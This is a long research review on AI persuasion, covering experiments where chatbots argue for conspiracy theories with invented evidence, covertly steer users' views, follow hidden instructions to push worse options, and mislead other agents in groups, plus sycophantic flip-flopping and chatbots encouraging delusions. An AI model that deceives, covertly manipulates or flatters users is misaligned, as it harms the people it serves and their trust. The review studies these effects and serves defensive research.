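*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that come close to testing this. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and was allowed to invent evidence. An AI fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

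In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed. Average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who started at the average of 55 and moved by the average amount would have multiplied their odds that the theory was true by about 1.8 after hearing the false case, or divided them by about 1.6 after hearing the true one. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, but this reversed when the researchers pooled all four experiments and left out conversations where the chatbot had not cooperated.

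Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far, a difference that the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues, who found the same pattern in their fourth experiment, suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. This would make sense if, for some theories, a chatbot can cite a decisive fact for the true side but can only imitate one for the false side. But some of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and because the average was above 50, more people probably had room to fall that far than to rise that far.

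The standard GPT-4o, with its safety training intact, argued for the theories just as readily and nearly as effectively. In the third experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 before, while arguments against them remained about as effective, lowering it by 11.0 points.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations meant to support a theory, the chatbot didn't really support it. It often began by presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations the chatbot did as the researchers asked, but its effect was only 64% as large as before. True conclusions therefore had a real advantage, but it came from the persuader, because an honest chatbot can find less to say for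 a false conclusion. The audience showed little sign of being able to tell true conclusions from false ones.

A persuader that makes few false claims can still mislead. In the third experiment, only 5.9% of the chatbot's claims for the theories were false, down from 22.8% in the second, yet it still raised belief somewhat. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations, belief rose by between 5 and 12 points, depending on the experiment. The chatbot could emphasise suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them. The clever arguer sells the box the same way, and checking each claim separately doesn't expose the method.

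The fourth experiment used four newer models with their ordinary safety training, again with permission to invent evidence. Three behaved much as GPT-4o had.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

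The model that lied least was the most persuasive for the false side, though three models are far too few to establish a pattern. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote them. As a result, belief fell by 14 points. Whether a true conclusion has an advantage can therefore depend on how companies choose to train their models.

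In the same experiment, people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory raised the share of people willing to post against it by 22 percentage points. Claude, Grok and Gemini raised the share who would post in favour by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful in public, where being wrong has consequences. That would slow the spread of a false case, but friends would also have no chance to correct beliefs that people keep to themselves.

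### Correcting the record

Before leaving, everyone who had heard the case for a theory was told that the AI had probably given them false information. A fresh chatbot, given the whole earlier conversation, then talked with them and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One person in the second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence that it does rose from 49 to 99 after the chatbot argued for it, then fell to 10 after the correction.

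In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the true case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, but the original arguments kept their effect. The false case for a theory lost its effect after such a conversation. The truth advantage depends on this difference if checking is to favour true conclusions, and this result is the best direct evidence for it in these experiments.

Still, the correction was almost an ideal check. It came immediately after an explicit warning, from a source with the entire transcript, and it addressed every false claim, so listeners didn't have to find any themselves. People who heard the false case and then the correction ended up less sceptical than those who heard only the case against, at 5.8 points below their starting belief rather than 12.1. The two kinds of conversation had different aims, so this is only a hint that some of the false case's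 effect remained after the correction. A harder test would correct a case built entirely from true but selective facts, because there would be no false claim to rebut.

### Is there a ceiling?

All of these effects are modest compared with some fears about AI persuasion. The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is sure that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, but that is an extreme case. Someone could agree with him and still expect an AI to be far more persuasive than any human on questions where people are unsure. An exploit that affected a long reflection would only need to work on questions like that.

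Some people think persuasion is already near its limit. They argue that intelligence can't make up for being able to send only text, just as a superb chess program playing with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. People often win others over without arguments, through a test drive, a salary or a friendship. Famous leaders are weaker evidence of the power of persuasion than they seem, because they usually arrived when many people already wanted someone like them. Rasputin's influence at the Russian court, for example, rested largely on the belief that he could heal the Tsar's haemophiliac son. Persuading others has also presumably helped people have children for a very long time, so the human mind may already be good at it in a way that it isn't good at mathematics.

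Others reply that exceptional human persuaders are evidence of how much room there is for greater persuasiveness. Scott Alexander argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the most extreme case so far is the limit. His analogy is an ancient Athenian who might have thought nothing could get much colder than a winter's day in Athens. He also argues that L. Ron Hubbard, who founded Scientology, may look like the most successful cult leader possible only because people stop using the word "cult" for anyone more successful. His next example is Hitler, who joined a party of about 55 people and came to rule Germany. A related argument is that most people are susceptible to some persuader, even if no persuader works on everybody, so an AI that could imitate whichever one suited each listener would do better than any single human.

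If the last argument is right, tailoring a case to the listener should help a great deal, but in the 2025 experiments it added less than half a point. The models knew only a few facts about each person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, and someone who knew a listener well might do better. Still, the small gain is some evidence that people differ less in what persuades them than the argument requires.

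The AI beat all the debaters in the contest, so the best human persuaders are not at the limit, at least in writing. But it had no lead when it had to write at their length and speed. If there were much stronger arguments of about 50 words, one might expect the AI to have found some of them. A sceptic could reasonably say that it was only better at delivering more arguments of the same kind. But neither the debaters nor the AI searched much, since each wrote a reply and sent it. The AI models were also given instructions but no special training for persuasion, so their results don't show what a determined search would find.

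Another possible limit is that a lasting change of mind is slow to confirm, as it was for Dai's attacker, which makes it hard to train a system to produce one. In the 2025 experiments, though, a reward model based on ratings taken straight after the conversations was enough to make open models more persuasive. So even if AI systems could become much more persuasive than today's chatbots, the easiest gains to reach are those that people can measure within minutes.

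### Fast conversations and slow reasoning

None of the experiments allowed much deliberation. In the contest with the debaters, a conversation had at most ten exchanges and ended if either side was silent for four minutes. Anyone who stopped for longer to read about the subject or ask a friend would have been cut off. No one presented the other side, and people gave their ratings immediately afterwards. They were also paid volunteers with little at stake, so many had no strong reason to check anything.

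The results therefore describe the opinions people would hold at the start of deliberation. If Nguyen is right about when people stop checking, an argument that moves someone by 13 points and also makes them feel well informed may leave them less inclined to look further. The experimenters could test this by letting people look up the chatbot's claims after the conversation and counting how many do. An argument that persuades many people but prompts them to check its claims would be much less worrying than one that persuades fewer people and leaves them feeling no need to check.

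There are a few hints about how more careful people would respond. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. In the conspiracy experiments, more educated people and frequent AI users were slightly harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. These differences are all small, which suggests that knowledge weakens the effect without removing it. But they come from comparing different people, and someone who spent a month studying the question might change by more than that.

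The subject matter also limits what the experiments can show. A second chatbot can demonstrate that some claims about aircraft trails are false. But whether a country should raise its minimum wage depends partly on facts and partly on values, and Hackenburg and colleagues could check only the facts. There would be even less to check in questions about what is ultimately valuable. When the researchers contacted participants again several months after the conversations, most of the change in their opinions had disappeared.

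## Do persuasive arguments lose their hold over time?

A person whose opinion shifts during a conversation may later return to their old view because they forget the argument, think it over and reject it, or hear somebody argue the opposite. People forget good arguments as easily as bad ones, so an effect that fades does not show that they have reasoned their way out of a mistake. Over time, people may also hear the same argument again, which may strengthen its effect.

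### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked with their AI systems, debaters and canvassers. Typically about ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of them rated the same policy proposals again. The AI had originally moved their opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People whom the AI or a canvasser had asked for a donation received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

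If the AI's effect on opinion shrank at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months. It probably shrank faster at first, since people tend to forget most quickly soon after learning something. Some of the fading may begin before the conversation ends. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate a claim again after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5. About half hardly changed their ratings. The others moved a long way toward the chatbot's position early on, then drifted partly back, ending roughly 44 points out of 100 closer to it than they started.

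In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI kept 14% of its persuasive effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. The margins of error are wide, about 3% to 26% for the AI and 0% to 26% for the humans, but the results give no sign that the AI's gains were unusually short-lived. The researchers might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, fast messages may have left little time for scrutiny, and earlier research suggests that opinions people form without much scrutiny are the least likely to last. The researchers also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the experimenter. That applies only to the 1.9 points that survived, and some of the 11 points that vanished may have come from politeness.

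The follow-up doesn't show whether people saw through the arguments or forgot them. An experimenter could find out by showing people their old conversation and asking for another rating. If they had forgotten the argument, it should persuade them again, at least in part, but if they had found a flaw in it, it should not. Another test would compare how long true and false arguments keep their effect, because forgetting should weaken both at a similar rate while scrutiny should weaken the false ones faster. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories, they corrected the false claims before participants left. They did this with good reason, but it kept them from measuring how long a false argument's effect lasts when nobody corrects it.

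Some evidence suggests that true arguments can have lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its evidence to each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

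The journal *Science*, which published the paper, has since issued a warning about it. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the rules for screening participants were applied inconsistently in the paper and the published analysis, and problems with the public dataset made some of the figures hard to reproduce. The authors say a reanalysis upholds their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than it once seemed.

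Two months is also a much easier test than ten. If the AI's effect on policy opinions had faded at the steady rate above, about two-thirds of it would have remained after two months. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that AI conversations reduced Americans' polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, with effects that lasted a month. None of these results rules out a large loss later.

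How long persuasion lasts may also depend on the subject. Someone who learns that a supposedly faked photograph has an ordinary explanation has an answer ready whenever the photograph comes up, while someone who hears ten reasons for a policy will probably hear reasons against it within a few months. *Just the Facts* (2026) gives this idea some support. A chatbot whose instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned counterargument did much less to reduce conspiracy beliefs than one that could use them. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies cut its factual claims from 26 per conversation to 18 but made no detectable difference. A few decisive facts may therefore account for most of the effect in arguments about conspiracy theories, and a few facts are easier to remember than dozens.

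If arguments lose their hold mostly because people forget them, that fading offers little protection during a long reflection. People who set out to deliberate write arguments down and reread them, so an exploitative argument they had only forgotten could work on them again.

### More time to think

Looking slightly longer did little to protect people in the wormhole experiments, but someone with a minute to spare can also reason about what they see. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested whether this helps by showing 1,635 people real political headlines, some true and some false. People in the main condition first judged each headline under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little capacity for reasoning. They then judged it again with no time limit and nothing to remember.

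On the second judgment, people believed the false headlines less and the true ones about as much as before. This happened whether or not the headline suited their politics, so they were not just using the extra time to defend their own side. Checking can increase the advantage of truth only if this pattern holds.

But a headline makes a claim without giving much of an argument for it. Readers can compare it with what they already know about politicians and the world, and they often need only a moment's thought to notice that it is implausible. Nobody had selected these false headlines to remain convincing on reflection. People had less background knowledge to draw on in the logic puzzles that Trouche and colleagues used, and writing out an argument for their own answer barely improved it. A reader with an unfamiliar moral argument may be more like the people solving puzzles than the people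 judging headlines.

The amount of thinking is easier to vary in AI models, because some can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer and users can switch this off. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), models tried to talk one another out of correct answers to exam questions. Listeners were less likely to adopt the wrong answer when their reasoning was turned on, by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its finished argument and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning.

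The same experiments showed that the quality of that reasoning had little effect on how persuasive it was. Zhao and colleagues replaced the persuader's reasoning with other material, most of it matched for length, and counted how often the listener switched to the wrong answer.

| What the persuader added to its argument | Listener switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
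| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| Random text fragments | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| A different model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Repeating the conclusion persuaded listeners more than giving reasons for it. They seem to have treated length as a sign of a good case, as people may treat the number of claims in a conversation. Content still mattered, since reasoning that didn't match the argument made it less persuasive than no reasoning at all. But the conclusion and confident phrases influenced listeners more than the steps of the explanation did.

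Thinking for longer can also make a model's answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting problems that contained irrelevant details. Some models, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude, became less accurate the longer they reasoned, because they grew more likely to use those details. A human reader can make the same mistake by assuming that everything in an argument is relevant.

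These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But as in the headline study, thinking helped most when the thinker knew something relevant to the answer. Zhao and colleagues measured resistance to false answers only on questions the listener had first answered correctly, and found that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than of fact.

### The limit on attention

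Outside experiments, most people don't spend fourteen minutes on a persuasive argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

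Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation's effect was about eleven times as large as the covert one, but the covert effect was tiny on both measures. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

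The comparison is limited because the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so someone who rarely talked to it about economics heard few of its arguments. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect presumably had less time to fade. Even if that effect later shrank as much as the AI's effect on British policy opinions did, about 3 points would remain.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks the gap between persuasion in experiments and in ordinary life is general. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that people in experiments sign up, volunteer their attention and read long messages from a source they trust by default. He finds few signs of AI persuasion elsewhere. One American campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026 got a reply from 1.7% of them, and only 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or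 more, or two or three of every thousand voters texted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience, and many such operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

His evidence from the midterm elections is weaker. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and advertisements differ from conversations. The figures on replies are more convincing because they show directly where the persuasion stopped.

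Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention at all is harder. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter it wins over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, even though an AI conversation costs almost nothing to produce, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

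This is a good argument about elections, but it is much weaker for people who reflect on purpose. They look for the strongest arguments on a question, read them to the end and discuss them, so they are more like the group that had the open conversation than the group whose chatbot occasionally slipped in a remark. They also look for objections, which the people in the open conversation had no chance to do.

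Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of their users still called them helpful. Participants rated their options soon after the advice, so the experiment shows that an adviser can easily mislead people who consult it, but it doesn't show whether they would stay misled.

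Another reply is that people may eventually be unable to avoid AI persuasion. One suggestion in the online discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is that such systems could influence a person's friends and allies, and nearly everything that person reads. The eight-week experiment can't test this forecast about future systems, because only the chatbot was trying to persuade people in that experiment.

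Repeated conversations could also offset fading. At the steady rate of loss above, an effect would shrink by only about 17% in the month between monthly conversations. Effects would build up much faster than they faded if later conversations persuaded as well as the first, but later ones would probably persuade less, because the most receptive people would already have shifted their views and the best arguments would no longer be new. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future work.

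### When repetition does the persuading

As Nguyen notes, people are more likely to believe a statement they have met before, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found this effect even for statements that contradicted something people knew. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising with repetition, but the second showing raised them most and later ones added less and less.

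When people deliberate over an argument, they reread it, summarise it for others and hear it discussed, and each time it becomes more familiar. If that familiarity makes the argument slightly more believable each time, a person could mistake the effect for the argument standing up to scrutiny. The experiments used short factual statements, and the effect may be much smaller for a long argument that people are actively trying to refute. The eight-week experiment also gives some reason to doubt that low-key repetition changes political opinions much.

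People who revisit an argument with a chatbot's help have another problem, because repetition can also change the chatbot's answer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated the same false statement to seven AI models. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed the statement, and some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

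*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by repeating the same pressure for ten turns after the model had made a correct medical decision. Simply disagreeing changed its answer most often, in 22.7% of cases, but the model usually returned to its original answer after about one turn. Naming a particular wrong answer changed its answer less often but for longer, and left its final accuracy lowest, at 84.1%. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth turns, so a test that challenged the model only once would have missed most of these changes.

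Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake of defending their answers too strongly. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports on 72 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group who tried to check GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely it defended those answers. When someone keeps questioning a chatbot, it may therefore give in or argue harder, and neither response depends on new evidence.

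At worst, the person and the chatbot may reinforce each other in what researchers call a *delusional spiral*, a long exchange in which the user's false beliefs grow and the chatbot encourages them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), led by Jared Moore, analyses nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who said that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, and messages declaring romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations.

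The users in these logs took their time and returned to the same ideas repeatedly, but they had no independent check, because the chatbot was responding to what they had already told it. Each return could feel to them like another test that the idea had passed.

We can't tell from the logs how often this happens, because the researchers selected people who had already come to harm. We also can't tell whether long conversations deepen delusions, people who are becoming deluded talk to a chatbot for longer, or both.

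## Do discussion and diversity filter out bad arguments?

Other people can provide the independent check that chatbot users in a delusional spiral lack, because they bring their own knowledge and reasons for doubt. When a group discusses some kinds of problems, one person who sees the answer can convince everyone else. It is less clear that discussion filters out arguments chosen for their persuasiveness, because the members of a group may all have the same weaknesses.

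### When the right answer wins

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose the A, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10 to 20% of people solve the puzzle alone. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998), 70 to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups.

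Perhaps groups reason well because the most confident person wins, and confident people are more often right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this with another puzzle in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

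Of 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% solved it after discussion in groups of three to five. All 11 groups in which someone had understood the puzzle beforehand settled on the right answer, although in four of them someone else was the most confident. The researchers excluded one group that had rejected the right answer, because its members had argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers or people in civil unions.

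The team also showed people a single written argument against their own answer. Of those who started with the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one, while nobody who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. The researchers then changed the puzzle so that "impossible to tell" became correct and reused the old argument for "yes", which convinced only one person in 26. An argument that only looked good therefore rarely persuaded readers, at least when they could check its logic in a few seconds.

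Good arguments can also survive retelling. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, passed arguments for the right answer to the same puzzle down chains of eight "generations". At each step, someone whose mind the argument had changed wrote their own version for the next group of readers. The later versions were as convincing as the early ones. People seemed to rebuild the reasoning instead of copying it, since most of those convinced by an incomplete argument then wrote a complete one.

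Other cues had much less influence. Telling people that 45 of 50 others had given a different answer changed nobody's mind. When the experimenters announced the right answer without an argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, but few of them could then justify it to anyone else.

These chains don't show that bad arguments disappear, because the researchers passed on only correct ones. The team also modeled a larger population, in which 10% of each generation find the right answer alone and a correct argument convinces half of the others who encounter it. About 18% end up right if everyone encounters one argument from the previous generation, and about half do if everyone encounters three. But the model assumes that wrong arguments never persuade people who have the right answer, and an exploit might do that.

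The puzzles also have answers that people recognise once they see them. Psychologists call such answers *demonstrable*, and discussion works less well without them. In the 2014 study, ten-year-olds tried a problem about a stamp collector's profits, and only 8 of the 13 groups where someone had the right answer settled on it. Groups often followed their most confident children instead. In an older study that Trouche and colleagues describe, discussion made children worse at a physics problem that depended on a distinction they had not yet learned. For some probability puzzles, arguments for the official answer persuade people no better than arguments against it, and experts long disagreed about those answers. Disputes about what is valuable are probably more like these cases than like the card puzzle.

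### A hundred judges with the same weakness

People who can't demonstrate an answer may still do well together if their mistakes cancel out. The model of search used earlier makes it possible to work out how well. In that model, an argument's force is its merit plus a cue error, and the errors have a variance of σ². Suppose that k judges rate the argument and the community goes by their average. Suppose also that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average error is then

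σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

This comes from adding the k variances, each σ², to the k(k − 1) covariances between different judges, each ρσ², and dividing by k². Adding judges shrinks only the second term, (1 − ρ)σ²/k, so the variance never falls below ρσ², the part of the error they all share.

In the table, σ is 1 and a persuader on each side chooses the best of 1,000 arguments for this panel. As before, no argument for the false conclusion has any merit.

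| Panel | Variance of average error | Force of the best argument for the truth | Force of the best argument for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 4.58 | 3.24 |
| 100 judges, ρ = 0 | 0.01 | 3.26 | 0.32 |
| 100 judges, ρ = 0.3 | 0.31 | 3.71 | 1.80 |
| 100 judges, ρ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 4.47 | 3.08 |

Adding judges helps only when their errors differ. A hundred judges with unrelated errors are almost impossible to fool. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are about as reliable as three independent judges, and at 0.9 they are barely better than one.

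Searching also removes the warning that disagreement would normally give. When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, an ordinary worthless argument impresses about half of a 100-judge panel. The argument that wins the search impresses about 98 of them, because the judges' individual errors cancel out and the search selects for the error they share. Near-unanimous agreement could therefore mean that an argument is very good, or that someone has found a weakness common to all the judges.

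Independent judges disagree more often than one might expect. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated the outcomes for twenty independent advisers who each have a 90% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet in 61% of cases at least two advisers are on each side. A panel that splits much less often than this may be facing easy questions, or its members may be making the same mistakes. In the paper's simulations, panels with correlated judgments split less often and could be unanimously wrong more often.

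According to the research that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews, people prefer picking the opinion they judge best to averaging several, but they rarely do better than a simple average. They also talk to one another, which changes their errors.

### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

When people who already lean one way discuss a question, they often end up leaning further that way, which social psychologists call *group polarisation*. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which about sixty people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, so the cities moved further apart. Members of each group also came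 to agree more closely with one another.

This happens partly because people share the arguments they know. Suppose six people meet. Five each know a different argument for a policy, and the sixth knows one against it. After they talk, all six know five arguments for and one against. Even the sceptic now has some reason to change sides, although there may be four more good arguments against the policy that none of them has heard. The group has treated a lopsided sample of arguments as a fair one, as did the players who never saw the rewards they had missed.

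Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, adds that when members of a group agree, they accumulate arguments and have little reason to look for flaws in them.

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are designed to prevent both problems. Organisers invite a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts from competing sides, and answer the same survey before and after. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 such polls. They found no routine or strong polarisation, and the slight pattern they did find was towards moderation. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues report on a long weekend at which more than 500 American voters discussed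 five major issues. Compared with a control group, the voters' policy views became less polarised, and their dislike of the other party fell.

Fishkin worked on both studies, so more evaluations from people with no stake in the method would be useful. Still, the difference from the Colorado groups makes sense, since the polls mix people who disagree and give them arguments from both sides.

Two parties can move closer together, though, and both end up further from the truth. The polls' results also depend on who writes the briefing papers and picks the experts. Balance keeps people from hearing only one side's known arguments, but it can't protect them from an argument that both sides find convincing for a bad reason.

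### When talking less works better

If discussion makes people's errors more alike, a community might sometimes do better by communicating less. Kevin Zollman explored this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know that. In each round, they test whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs correctly. If everyone comes to think the new treatment is worse, nobody tests it again, and the community never discovers its mistake.

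Communities in which everybody saw every result agreed sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often. Suppose the old treatment works half the time and the new one 55% of the time. About 26% of ten-patient trials of the new treatment will have fewer than five successes by chance. In a fully connected community, an unlucky run of such trials discourages everybody at once. In a less connected one, some scientists haven't seen those results and keep testing the new treatment.

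In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman argues that a community needs disagreement to last long enough for the evidence to come in, but not indefinitely. For example, some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, but most researchers dropped the idea after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman found that a community can preserve useful disagreement either by limiting what its members hear or by giving them very strong initial opinions. If it does both, the disagreement never ends and the community doesn't settle on the truth.

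Talking less may help only in unusual cases. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that it helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small trials and little difference between the treatments. On easier problems, full communication was about as reliable, and faster. Questions of value may well be hard in this sense, but the models can't show whether they are, because the simulated scientists get new evidence in every round and people arguing about ethics often don't.

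These scientists are honest, but a related model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2020) adds a propagandist. Policymakers hear from a few scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on only the real results that favour the worse option. The scientists can agree on the truth while the policymakers become confident of the opposite. The tobacco industry used a similar method when it publicised genuine studies that cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease.

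The effect can be very large. Suppose scientists run 100 trials of the new treatment with ten patients each. About 26 trials will look bad, and in those the treatment will have worked for only about 35% of patients. A policymaker who knows that the true rate is either 45% or 55%, and who takes these 26 trials as a fair sample, will typically think the odds are millions to one that the treatment is worse. All 100 trials together would typically give even longer odds that it is better. A single trial with 1,000 patients would have had only about a one in 1,500 chance of looking bad. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that the propagandist did best when scientists ran many small studies.

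The same method would work with arguments. Someone who wanted to mislead a community could collect honest but weak objections to a true view from many people and circulate only those. Each objection would pass a check of its source and facts, and they would all seem to have come from the community itself.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents now often work in groups. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent answered questions after reading the answers and reasons of five others, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

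Most models held up reasonably well against one or two misleading agents, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five were misleading, so most of the loss came from being outnumbered. A persuasive minority still had some effect, since the deciding agent became less accurate as a lone misleading agent's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. In several tasks, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family lost more accuracy to a larger Qwen model than to OpenAI's GPT-4o, perhaps because models that reason alike are better at persuading each other. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

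Groups can also fail without an attacker. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves problems to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Putting them in a group chat or having them criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

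If readers behave the same way, a larger audience could be less likely to catch an error. Suppose a lone reader has a 50% chance of checking a particular step in an argument, but each reader in a group of ten has only a 5% chance because they assume someone else will check it. The chance that anyone in the group checks the step is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each of the ten may also take the others' silence as a sign that the step is sound.

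### Does a shared adviser make people err alike?

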